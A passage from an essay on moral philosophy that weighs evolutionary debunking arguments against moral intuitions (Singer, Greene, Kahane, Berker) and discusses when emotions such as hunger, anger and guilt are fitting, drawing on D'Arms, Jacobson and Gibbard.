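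The intuitions Singer keeps may still have ordinary causes. A parent who would rather lose one child than five is counting lives, and the habit could extend to strangers. Impartiality could also have come from religious teaching that all people are equal before God. Singer himself explains common attitudes to abortion and euthanasia by nearly 2,000 years of Christian influence, so he can't ignore such causes for the intuitions he accepts. His claim that people reach the utilitarian verdict by using reasoning to override an emotion relied partly on Greene's response-time findings, which the later reanalysis did not support.

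The philosopher Guy Kahane adds that Sidgwick's axiom requires people to count everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what is good. Utilitarians usually answer that pleasure is good and pain is bad, and few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation. If an intuition is discredited because it was useful to our ancestors, this one is discredited too. Utilitarians would then have an instruction to maximize the good but no account of what the good is.

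Singer could reply that a cause discredits an intuition only if it has no connection with the truth, and that careful thought is connected with the truth. Street would ask how he knows that this holds for moral thought. Singer concedes that it is not easy even to say what would count as a rational basis for a moral judgement, but he thinks the attempt is worthwhile because he sees no other way to avoid scepticism.

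Selim Berker makes a different objection to arguments of this type. He argues that to dismiss the footbridge verdict, one must already judge that physical contact makes no moral difference. Someone who already accepts this hardly needs the evolutionary story, and someone who rejects it will think that evolution happened to make people sensitive to something important. Singer partly agrees, saying that Greene's data can't prove a normative view without a normative argument.

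The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proposes testing the evolutionary explanation with a case in which a switch works a lever that knocks the man off the bridge. If people still object, close physical violence can't fully explain their objection. Research on trolley cases already suggests that force is not all that matters.

### When hunger and guilt misfire

Hunger can go wrong, even though nobody asks whether it is true. Children who can't produce leptin, the hormone that signals to the brain how much fat the body has stored, feel starved even when they are severely overweight, and treating them with it reduces their appetite. Their hunger is mistaken because its function is to keep the body supplied with energy, and the body already has plenty.

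Moral feelings can misfire in the same sense. If anger evolved to deter cheats, it misfires when people get angry at a vending machine that keeps their money. But by the same standard, contempt for outsiders is working properly if favouring one's own group helped our ancestors to reproduce. Distress about famine on another continent may be a malfunction, yet few people who feel it would want a cure. Knowing what a feeling evolved to do doesn't tell people whether to act on it. Hunger evolved to make people eat, for example, but a hunger striker may still have good reason to refuse food.

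The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argue that emotions have their own standard. An emotion is *fitting* if its object really is the way it seems to the person feeling the emotion. Fear of a dog is fitting if the dog is dangerous, and envy of a rival is fitting if the rival has something worth having that the envious person lacks.

In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), D'Arms and Jacobson warn against confusing whether a feeling fits its object with whether it would be good or right to have that feeling. It may be unkind to envy a friend's success, but that doesn't make the success less enviable. A cruel joke can be funny even if one ought not to laugh. Whether a feeling fits is also separate from whether it is useful. If someone offered you a million dollars to be afraid of a kitten, you would have an excellent reason to try, but the kitten would be no more dangerous.

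By this standard, a feeling can be mistaken whatever its evolutionary history. Once the woman on the train saw that somebody had pushed the man, her anger no longer fitted what had happened, whether or not such anger had helped her ancestors.

Gibbard bases a theory of morality on emotion by connecting wrongness with the norms for guilt and anger. On his view, an act is wrong if it is fitting to feel guilty for doing it. D'Arms and Jacobson objected in 1994 that this is circular, since guilt seems to be fitting only if one has done something wrong. If guilt includes the thought that one has done wrong, it can't explain what wrongness is, but if it is a cruder feeling without that thought, it may be fitting where nobody has done wrong. For example, a careful driver who kills a child that runs into the road will probably feel something like guilt, and many people would think less of him if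 he didn't.

Hunger avoids the circle because a doctor can measure a child's fat and blood sugar without asking how hungry anybody feels. Some of the conditions for fitting anger are just as easy to check. Camera footage could show whether somebody pushed the man on the train. But if he could have kept his balance by letting go of his phone, the passengers would have to make a moral judgement to decide whether he owes the woman an apology.
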